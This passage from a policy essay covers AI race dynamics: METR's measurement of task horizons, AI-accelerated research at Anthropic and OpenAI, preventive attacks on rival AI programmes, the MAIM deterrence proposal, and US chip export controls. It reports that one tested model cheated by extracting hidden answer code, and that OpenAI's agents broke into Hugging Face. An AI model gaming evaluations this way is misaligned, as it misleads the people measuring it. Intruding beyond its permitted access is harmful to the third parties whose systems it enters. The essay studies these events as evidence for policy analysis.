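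METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* already called the larger set "nearly saturated". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was becoming harder to measure. METR's update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reported that one of these required models to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Developers need this kind of judgement to decide what to work on next, so the time horizon may overstate how close AI is to doing research without people.

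### What a lag in months means

The same lag in months can mean very different gaps in ability. If a model trails by *L* months and the horizon doubles every *T* months, the leader's horizon is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long.

| Doubling time | Four-month lag | Eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 4 times |
| One month | 16 times | 256 times |

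Suppose the follower is four months behind the leader and its best model has a horizon of ten hours. If horizons double every four months, the leader's best model has a horizon of 20 hours. If they double every month, the leader's is 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Nobody has measured a monthly doubling, and nobody knows how a 16-fold difference in task length would translate into military power.

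A lag measured in months can also fail to show that a leader is pulling away. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and both sides' horizons double every four months, so the leader's horizon is four times as long as the follower's. The leader's horizon then starts doubling every two months, while the follower's still doubles every four. Eight months later, the leader's horizon is 16 times as long as the follower's, but the lag is still eight months, because the follower has only just reached the level the leader had when it sped up. A government that tracked only the lag would not see during those eight months that it was falling further behind.

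### AI that helps to build AI

AI might shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research. Two companies assessed their own progress toward this in September 2026. Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks lasting a few days.

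OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update, reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They also completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

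The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 times or three times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

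The whole industry may not have doubled its pace. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, and different methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but higher spending could still have contributed by paying for researchers, data and experiments.

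Naam also thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of how well AI does real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 to 41 times higher. One doubling every four months would close that gap in less than two years, but Naam finds that the length of task on which agents at OpenAI reach 80% success is growing much more slowly. Agents may be improving faster at succeeding sometimes than at succeeding reliably.

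None of this evidence shows a self-sustaining loop, in which AI develops its successors without people and each generation speeds up the next. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers rather than working alone, and OpenAI still describes people as central to its research. But METR saw signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more. It found no clear obstacle to further progress over the next year, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

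Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But one doubling of the pace at one company does not show that the acceleration will compound.

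### Three readings for one model

Measuring a single model can be hard even with its developer's help. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version OpenAI called "railfree". The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

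METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. By most estimates, that is more than twice the American lead over China. The choice of figure also affects which company seems to be ahead. The lowest puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

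METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. A foreign government could make a similar judgement, but would have to do so without OpenAI's internal scores and explanations.

### What a rival government could see

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks governments can already make informed estimates of each other's compute, since large data centres are hard to hide. But a company may rent a data centre in another country, and an observer cannot easily tell what the chips are being used for. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips. If METR is right that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, a rival that counted chips and measured electricity use could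 have missed the acceleration.

Published test scores would not have shown much of Anthropic's acceleration, because much of the evidence for it comes from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump in ability and otherwise an unchanged pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

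Spies might learn more, because AI companies' security is still weak. Brundage cites a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and an alleged theft of trade secrets from Google. A rival that stole a model could test it directly. It would still face METR's problem of deciding what the results meant, and a copy of today's model would not show how quickly the next one was improving. Stolen research plans or internal scores might be more useful for judging that pace.

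A company could publish the missing information, but this would help its competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also acknowledged that policymakers find it hard to judge the rate of progress from outside. The information that would best reassure a rival about the pace may also help it catch up.

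### Is speed or ambiguity the greater danger?

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close anyone is to it, and so may assume the worst about each other. She compares this with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks faster development could be safer if rivals could follow it through published tests, estimates of compute and information about new models.

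Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent misunderstandings once it arrives. A government might use it to predict how a rival would react to a blockade, or what sanctions would do to its own economy. Rivals could keep separate systems but agree on how to test them and present the results, so that their forecasts of a crisis were more alike. She accepts that AI could make mistakes and that leaders might trust it too much. A shared forecast also would not settle a conflict of interests, because both sides might correctly predict that one of them was about to lose.

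Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies under pressure to release models have less time to test them. He notes that outside testing often lasts days or weeks, whereas some companies used to hold models back for months. Armed forces under similar pressure might let automated systems react to each other faster than people could intervene. He calls the possible result a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up ways of communicating, but AI could change the military balance within weeks or months.

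Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Kreps is right, even a much faster race could leave a decade of ambiguity, but if Brundage is right, little of that period remains and governments have hardly any time to prepare. Brundage also forecast that AI would be superhuman in almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, which looks too early given how often OpenAI's agents still failed at research tasks in October 2026.

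Kreps's case depends more on visibility than on speed. Fast progress that everyone can see may well be safer than slow progress in secret, but governments could also try to make slow progress visible. Events in 2026 suggest that fast progress is harder to make visible. METR's tests became too easy within months, and Anthropic finished training new models while METR was still assessing Anthropic's pace.

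The end of the "missile gap" also raises a problem for Kreps's use of the Cold War. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, and American officials said so publicly. Better information calmed American fears, but Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to offset a weakness that both sides could now see.

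### What would settle the dispute

The collection's editors think the answer depends on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure and whether it also makes companies and governments more secretive. Researchers could check whether companies disclose less and spend less time testing when competitors get closer. So far the evidence on disclosure is mixed. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at real research tasks, while Anthropic gave METR unusual access and then removed much of what METR found.

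Competition does not always displace safety work. OpenAI reports that the working time it devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. But the break-in may have caused much of the increase, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

The behaviour of governments would be more direct evidence. If threats, sabotage or military alerts tended to follow clear news that a rival was advancing quickly, that would support Brundage's view. If they tended to follow rumours or conflicting estimates and subsided once better information arrived, that would support Kreps's. Comparing what intelligence agencies believed about foreign AI programmes with what those programmes had achieved would also help, but the records needed for this may stay secret for decades.

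The Federation of American Scientists asks whether evidence about AI will arrive before governments have to act. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The public learned that the threshold might have been crossed almost four months after that date, about as long as the horizon takes to double.

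## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

There is no public evidence that any government has attacked a rival's AI programme to slow it down. Forecasts of such attacks rest on theories of preventive war, a few exercises, and what governments have done about rivals' nuclear programmes. Researchers at RAND think a preventive war over AI is unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any serious bid for dominance, and want to use the threat of sabotage to discourage such bids.

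Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, counts missile strikes but also hacking, sabotage by insiders, assassination, and threats against researchers or investors. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power lines or the models themselves. A government unwilling to bomb a nuclear-armed state might still try to sabotage one of its training runs.

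### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI would tempt states to fight, supposing that it really would transform the balance of power. The newsletter Import AI quotes their four variables:

1. What kind of shift in power the government expects.
2. How well the different kinds of attack would work.
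3. What each would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, in the form of either a war or excessive demands.

A rough formula, which is not RAND's, shows how these fit together. Suppose a government would lose *L* if its rival gained a decisive lead in AI, and thinks this will happen with probability *q*. An attack would prevent it with probability *e* and would cost *c*. If the government thinks there is a probability *w* that it will have to fight an equally expensive war later anyway, only (1 − *w*)*c* is an extra cost of attacking now. It has a reason to attack if

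*qeL* > (1 − *w*)*c*

If *L* is 100, *q* is 30%, *e* is 20% and *c* is 10, an attack gains 6 on average and costs 10, so the government does not attack. If it comes to believe that war is 50% likely anyway, the extra cost of attacking falls to 5, which is less than the gain, so it attacks. A government's belief that war is likely can therefore help to cause a war.

According to Import AI, the RAND study finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar result from exercises about how the American government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would favour whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's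 usual procedures. This supports the RAND finding only mildly, because an aggressive response can stop well short of an attack.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive war. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the second conclusion to "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. Preventive attacks could include strikes and sabotage that do not lead to war.

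A state that alone has AGI might be more dangerous than one that is behind. The state that is behind has to act before AGI exists, guessing at what AGI will do, and against a stronger rival. The state with AGI knows that it works and may have better weapons because of it. Suppose this state would lose only 50 if its rival caught up, but is 90% sure that this will happen and thinks an attack is 60% likely to prevent it. The average gain from attacking is then 27 (0.9 × 0.6 × 50), well above the 10 it would lose by attacking.

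A clear leader might also start a war, though the case for having one mostly treats the challenger as the source of danger. If China were still four to eight months behind when an American company built AGI, the American government would soon have to choose between letting the monopoly end and using force to keep it. Chinese leaders can foresee this choice, and if they expected an American attack as soon as the United States had AGI, they would have more reason to act first. A leader that wants peace therefore faces the commitment problem again, because it has to convince its rivals, before it wins, that it will let them catch up.

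Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues also considered preventive war as one of the six ways in their article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. According to a summary by RAND, they thought none of the six was likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. That conclusion doesn't rule out the possibility that AI makes a war over something else more likely.

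Uncertainty about AGI may make the pressure to attack especially strong, because leaders can imagine the worst, according to a RAND paper summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. But it may also make them unwilling to take a great risk over a danger they cannot measure. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China has so far behaved as if a decisive moment were near. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

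### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. They predict that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and that a state which expects sabotage will not make such a bid. In their view, this deterrence largely exists already, because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

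"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly serious steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying on the project. It could then use insiders or hackers to degrade training runs covertly, so that the developers might blame ordinary faults. Next it would launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and after that physical attacks. To keep this system stable, the paper recommends that states make these steps widely known, build large data centres far from cities, and leave ordinary AI services alone. Inspections, perhaps carried out partly by AI, could show that a project was not a bid for dominance.

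Katzke and Futerman treat the likelihood of attack as a reason not to race, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want to make it a permanent check on everyone. If MAIM worked, it would create a balance of power that depended on sabotage instead of alliances. No country would become dominant, and none would have to trust another's promises.

The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable if the prize is large. Suppose a state gains *V* if its bid for dominance succeeds and loses *K* if it fails, and sabotage makes the bid fail with probability *m*. The bid is worthwhile if (1 − *m*)*V* is greater than *mK*, so deterrence requires *m* to be greater than *V*/(*V* + *K*). If *V* and *K* are equal, *m* has to be more than one half. If *V* is ten times *K*, *m* has to be more than about 91%.

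For sabotage to succeed, rivals must see the project in time, decide to act, and carry out an attack that works. If each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, *m* is 51%. To bring *m* to 91%, each step would have to be about 97% likely. Rivals could also raise *K* by threatening to do more than sabotage the project, but then any attack would be more likely to grow into a war.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because it requires each side to stay ready to strike first, whereas neither side could gain from a first strike under MAD. The comparison is fair, although Hendrycks and his co-authors would start with sabotage, which is far less destructive than a nuclear strike.

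### Seeing the project and agreeing on a red line

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was one of the first detailed critiques of MAIM. In Mazarr's account of the argument, intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

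Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised a similar objection in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A government can see a missile launch within minutes, but it may not be able to tell an ordinary training run from one that will produce superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that spies can learn a great deal about AI companies because the companies' security is poor, and that deterrence has worked before without perfect intelligence or exact red lines.

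Events in 2026 partly support each side. A government relying on public information would have missed much of Anthropic's acceleration, but a spy who could read the company's internal test scores would have seen it as it happened.

False alarms are a harder problem, because dangerous projects are presumably rare. Suppose 5% of a rival's large AI projects are bids for dominance, and an intelligence agency identifies 80% of these but also flags 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 40 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. A government might accept that error rate for covert sabotage but not for a missile strike.

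Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about the point at which AI enters a self-sustaining loop of improvement. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a red line there would come too late, because rivals might not notice the loop in time to stop it. He wants clearer and earlier limits. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check, but it could miss a breakthrough in algorithms and might forbid much harmless work.

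A threshold for attack based on how much AI research is done by AI would also be unclear. Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's research, but a rival cannot tell whether to act when that share reaches 30%, 60% or 90%.

Mueller points out that precise red lines have a drawback even when everyone understands them. A rival can safely go right up to the line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance. Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no known agreement on what either would treat as a bid for dominance, so each government would currently have to guess where the other's red line is.

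### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Mazarr thinks the threat lacks credibility because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But a saboteur may not need to hit that many to delay one company, which trains its newest model on a limited number of large clusters and could be set back by months if it lost one at the wrong moment. Mazarr's objection is stronger against MAIM as a way of stopping a whole country, because if one American laboratory lost its main data centre, others could carry on.

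Cyberattacks would be less provocative than missiles, but it is unclear how much they would achieve. The Stuxnet worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, examines why publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. He identifies three characteristics that have confined most of these operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. The record may therefore understate what a state with advanced AI could do, and be a better guide to what a state that has fallen behind could do.

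A trailing state would also need more than one successful attack. If it is eight months behind and each attack delays the leader by three months, it needs three to catch up. After each one, the leader will repair the weakness that let the attacker in. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage could hold back a well-protected programme for long. A supporter of MAIM can answer that the threat only has to make a bid for dominance unattractive. A government that expects repeated disruption might prefer to negotiate.

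Mazarr recounts a more basic difficulty that Rehman and colleagues identified. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could use it to block the attack. Rivals would therefore have to act early, when they knew least about the project. If they waited for better evidence, they might no longer be able to stop it.

Even a successful attack could escalate. The leader might want to retaliate against the attacker's data centres, but Mueller thinks this would be a weak deterrent, because a state losing the race could be happy to sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's. The leader would therefore have to threaten something the attacker valued more, and both sides would then have more to lose.

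A state would have to know who had attacked it before retaliating. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face found the intrusion but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI told it, according to press reports collected in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. Stella Biderman, head of the research group EleutherAI, said people would have called the break-in cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. Under MAIM, governments would expect sabotage, so they might be quicker to blame a rival for an accident. The warning channel Trump and Xi agreed to in September could help, but only if each side believed what the other told it.

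### The American nuclear monopoly and China's bomb

The nearest precedent for a monopoly on AGI is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had a bomb. Some American officers also favoured a preventive war. The United States never started one, and in 1950 President Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

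The United States let its nuclear monopoly end, which seems to count against RAND's second conclusion, but a state with an AGI monopoly might have the reliable means of attack and the sense of urgency that the American government lacked. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs and did not know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were. A war would also have exposed western Europe to the Soviet army. American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, so when the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, it was already too late for the United States to decide whether to preserve its monopoly.

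American officials had better warning about China. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) describes how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered air strikes and covert sabotage against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963, an American envoy in Moscow tried to find out whether Khrushchev would support joint action, but he showed no interest. According to a State Department study the following year, a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, and an attack would probably only delay them. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, a month before China tested its first bomb.

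The United States knew about the project and could have damaged it, but held back mainly because the expected shift in power seemed tolerable. This fits RAND's first variable well and supports Mueller's advice not to exaggerate what AGI could do. A Chinese government would have little reason to attack if it thought an American lead was like a few extra bombs, but much more if it thought the lead was like the arrival of the Spanish in Mexico.

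### Israel's raid on Iraq and the attacks on Iran

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad and all returned safely, but the raid's effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a much larger secret programme. That programme was making progress when the Gulf War of 1991 interrupted it. Supporters of the raid reply that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 was a clearer success, since Syria neither retaliated nor openly rebuilt it.

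The attacks on Iran were much larger. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the United States then struck the three main sites with very heavy bombs and cruise missiles. Estimates of how long this delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors lost track of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting ended after 12 days.

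On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in a much bigger campaign, which killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states, and its drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These strikes were retaliation in a war about other things and did not aim to stop anyone's AI from improving, so they are weak evidence about whether a state would attack preventively. But they show that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets.

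The two rounds in Iran illustrate the problem of delay. The attackers had excellent intelligence and control of the air, and the American president said the first strikes had obliterated the main sites. Yet the same two countries went to war with Iran again eight months later. An AI programme might recover faster than a nuclear one if its developers had kept copies of their models elsewhere and could rent other chips. It might recover more slowly if the attack destroyed scarce chips, which China would find harder to replace than the United States would.

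### When states attack nuclear programmes

Case studies tend to focus on famous attacks. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to correct for this in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), which covers 1941 to 2000. They collected every case they could find in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and compared these with pairs of states where neither happened. The attacks targeted only Germany, including a plant it controlled in occupied Norway, and later Iraq and Iran.

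Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack, or to think seriously about it, when the two countries had fought each other before, when the country developing the weapons was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests were far apart. States also seemed willing to accept considerable harm to themselves if they found the threat serious enough.

All three conditions hold for an American attack on a Chinese AI programme. The two countries fought in Korea, China is an autocracy, and their interests diverge over Taiwan and many other issues. The second condition does not hold for a Chinese attack on an American programme, because the United States is not an autocracy. If AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, the United States is more likely to attack than China. RAND's point about monopolists implies the same as long as America leads.

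However, the data cover only targets that had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but did not attack. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme to keep that rival from growing stronger. An open attack on an American or Chinese AI programme would be the first of its kind, although covert sabotage would have many precedents.

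### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Each works on a different part of the attacker's calculation.

Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed. Many of Mazarr's resilience measures are forms of denial, and a country can also shoot down missiles or conceal its most important sites. The defender has to spend most of the money in advance, and an attacker can still target whatever is left unprotected. Denial works badly against attacks that cost almost nothing, because an attacker may as well try even if the attack will probably fail. Mueller includes striking an enemy's forces before they can attack in denial, so its most aggressive form can itself be a preventive attack.

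The threat of punishment deters an attack when the attacker expects to lose more than it would gain. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably already deter large-scale bombing. They do much less to deter a rival from corrupting a training run, since nobody expects a nuclear war over that. Threats of smaller punishments would be more believable if the victim could identify the attacker. Mueller considers this ability clearly desirable, partly because it threatens only attackers.

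Reassurance makes peace more attractive to a rival. The leader might share some of its technology or let others see enough of its work to calm their suspicions. Rewards work best if they continue for as long as both sides behave well, because the recipient of a one-off gift can take it and attack anyway. Access to compute would suit this approach, since a supplier can renew it every year.

Formal promises can also help a little to prevent attacks. In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. The agreement has lasted through several military crises, though this may owe more to each side's fear of retaliation. Mazarr's proposed promise between the United States and China would be similar, but there are more data centres than reactors, and a government would be reluctant to list secret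 data centres.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on denial and is inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. The United States would make its AI industry better able to survive an attack and develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give its adversaries. The aim is to avoid a disaster however fast AGI arrives, and to leave later American leaders as many choices as possible.

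Rideout and MAIM conflict, because MAIM works only if AI programmes stay vulnerable. In the earlier calculation, sabotage stopped a bid for dominance 51% of the time when each of its three requirements was 80% likely. If better protection halved the chance that an attack would work, to 40%, sabotage would stop the bid about 26% of the time. The protected country would be safer from attack, but its rivals would be much less able to stop it from becoming dominant.

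Frelinger and Mueller's second measure, countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, partly makes up for this. A country that can survive what its rival builds has less need to stop the rival from building it. That is a better foundation for peace than constant readiness for sabotage if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AI. If he is wrong, a rival that expects to be unable to sabotage the leader's programme or survive its results has the strongest reason to attack before the leader's data centres are fully protected. A leader would therefore do better to make its rivals confident in their own defences before it secures its data centres against sabotage.

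Private companies own most of the American programme, and Mueller expects them to resist protective measures that make their work less efficient unless someone convinces them of the need. The industry's size and variety already make it hard to cripple. Mueller recommends that the government employ teams to think like attackers, because the most important weaknesses may have gone unnoticed.

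## Whether other states accept a leader's standards and control of computing power

A leader has less need to guard its AI programme against attack if other states are content with its rules. Organski expected satisfied states to stay at peace even when they were strong enough to fight. The case for a clear AI leader therefore depends partly on whether other governments accept its AI standards and its norms for computing power, and on how a rival reacts if the leader shuts it out.

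A government will probably accept a leader's terms if it does better under them than it would elsewhere. Suppose a country values access to the leader's compute at 10 and a rival supplier's weaker chips at 5, and loses 2 by meeting the leader's conditions, even if it is later cut off. If it sees a 10% chance of being cut off, the leader's offer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so it accepts. If it sees a 40% chance, the offer is worth only 4, and it buys from the rival. An unreliable leader can therefore lose followers even if its conditions are mild.

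### Supplying, conditioning and denying compute

A leader can supply computing power freely, supply it only to buyers that accept conditions such as safety tests and inspections, or deny it to a rival, offering nothing in return, to keep the rival from catching up.

The United States does all three through export licences. An American company needs a licence to send controlled chips to certain countries or customers, and the Commerce Department can approve the sale, refuse it or add conditions. It normally refuses when a "presumption of denial" applies. The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

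A licence does not show where a chip goes after the first buyer receives it. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location. In one proposed method, a server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km a millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 km away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make a chip in Beijing seem close to a server in Singapore without extracting the key.

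A stricter proposal would make chips stop working unless they received a new code every few weeks. The supplier could then enforce its conditions after the sale, but it could also switch off a customer's data centres during a crisis. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over a similar suspicion, that a chip designed for the Chinese market contained back doors. Nvidia denied that there were any. These checks also can't show whether a buyer tests its models for safety. Finding that out would require inspectors or trustworthy records of training runs.

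### American controls on China

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the limits, which the government tightened in October 2023. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, added their own restrictions in 2023.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Its stated aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to stop companies from "countries of concern" training advanced models on American chips. The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 750 H100s, to companies based in China or 21 other countries,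 according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, so the limit would affect projects much smaller than the largest in China.

Nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7% (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). If China's compute doubled every year, losing a third of it would set the country back about seven months. The rule will probably cause a delay of no more than that, since enforcement will be imperfect and Chinese chips will replace some of the loss.

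Supporters of the controls have good reason to think these measures preserve the American lead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Zhipu AI's delayed releases are further evidence. A longer lead also gives American developers more time to deal with safety problems, if they use it.

The military argument also has some merit. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon links to the Chinese armed forces, accounted for 272,000 of these, or 31%. Denying them chips could slow military research that needs large training runs. It would do less to stop an army from using a finished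 model, because that may take only a few chips.

Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that its exclusion from China had helped competitors attract more customers and developers, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants to sell there, but investors seemed to agree. The day after the November rule, shares in China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, rose by as much as 9%, while those of two Chinese AI developers fell by more than 6%.

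### The changing policy on H200 chips

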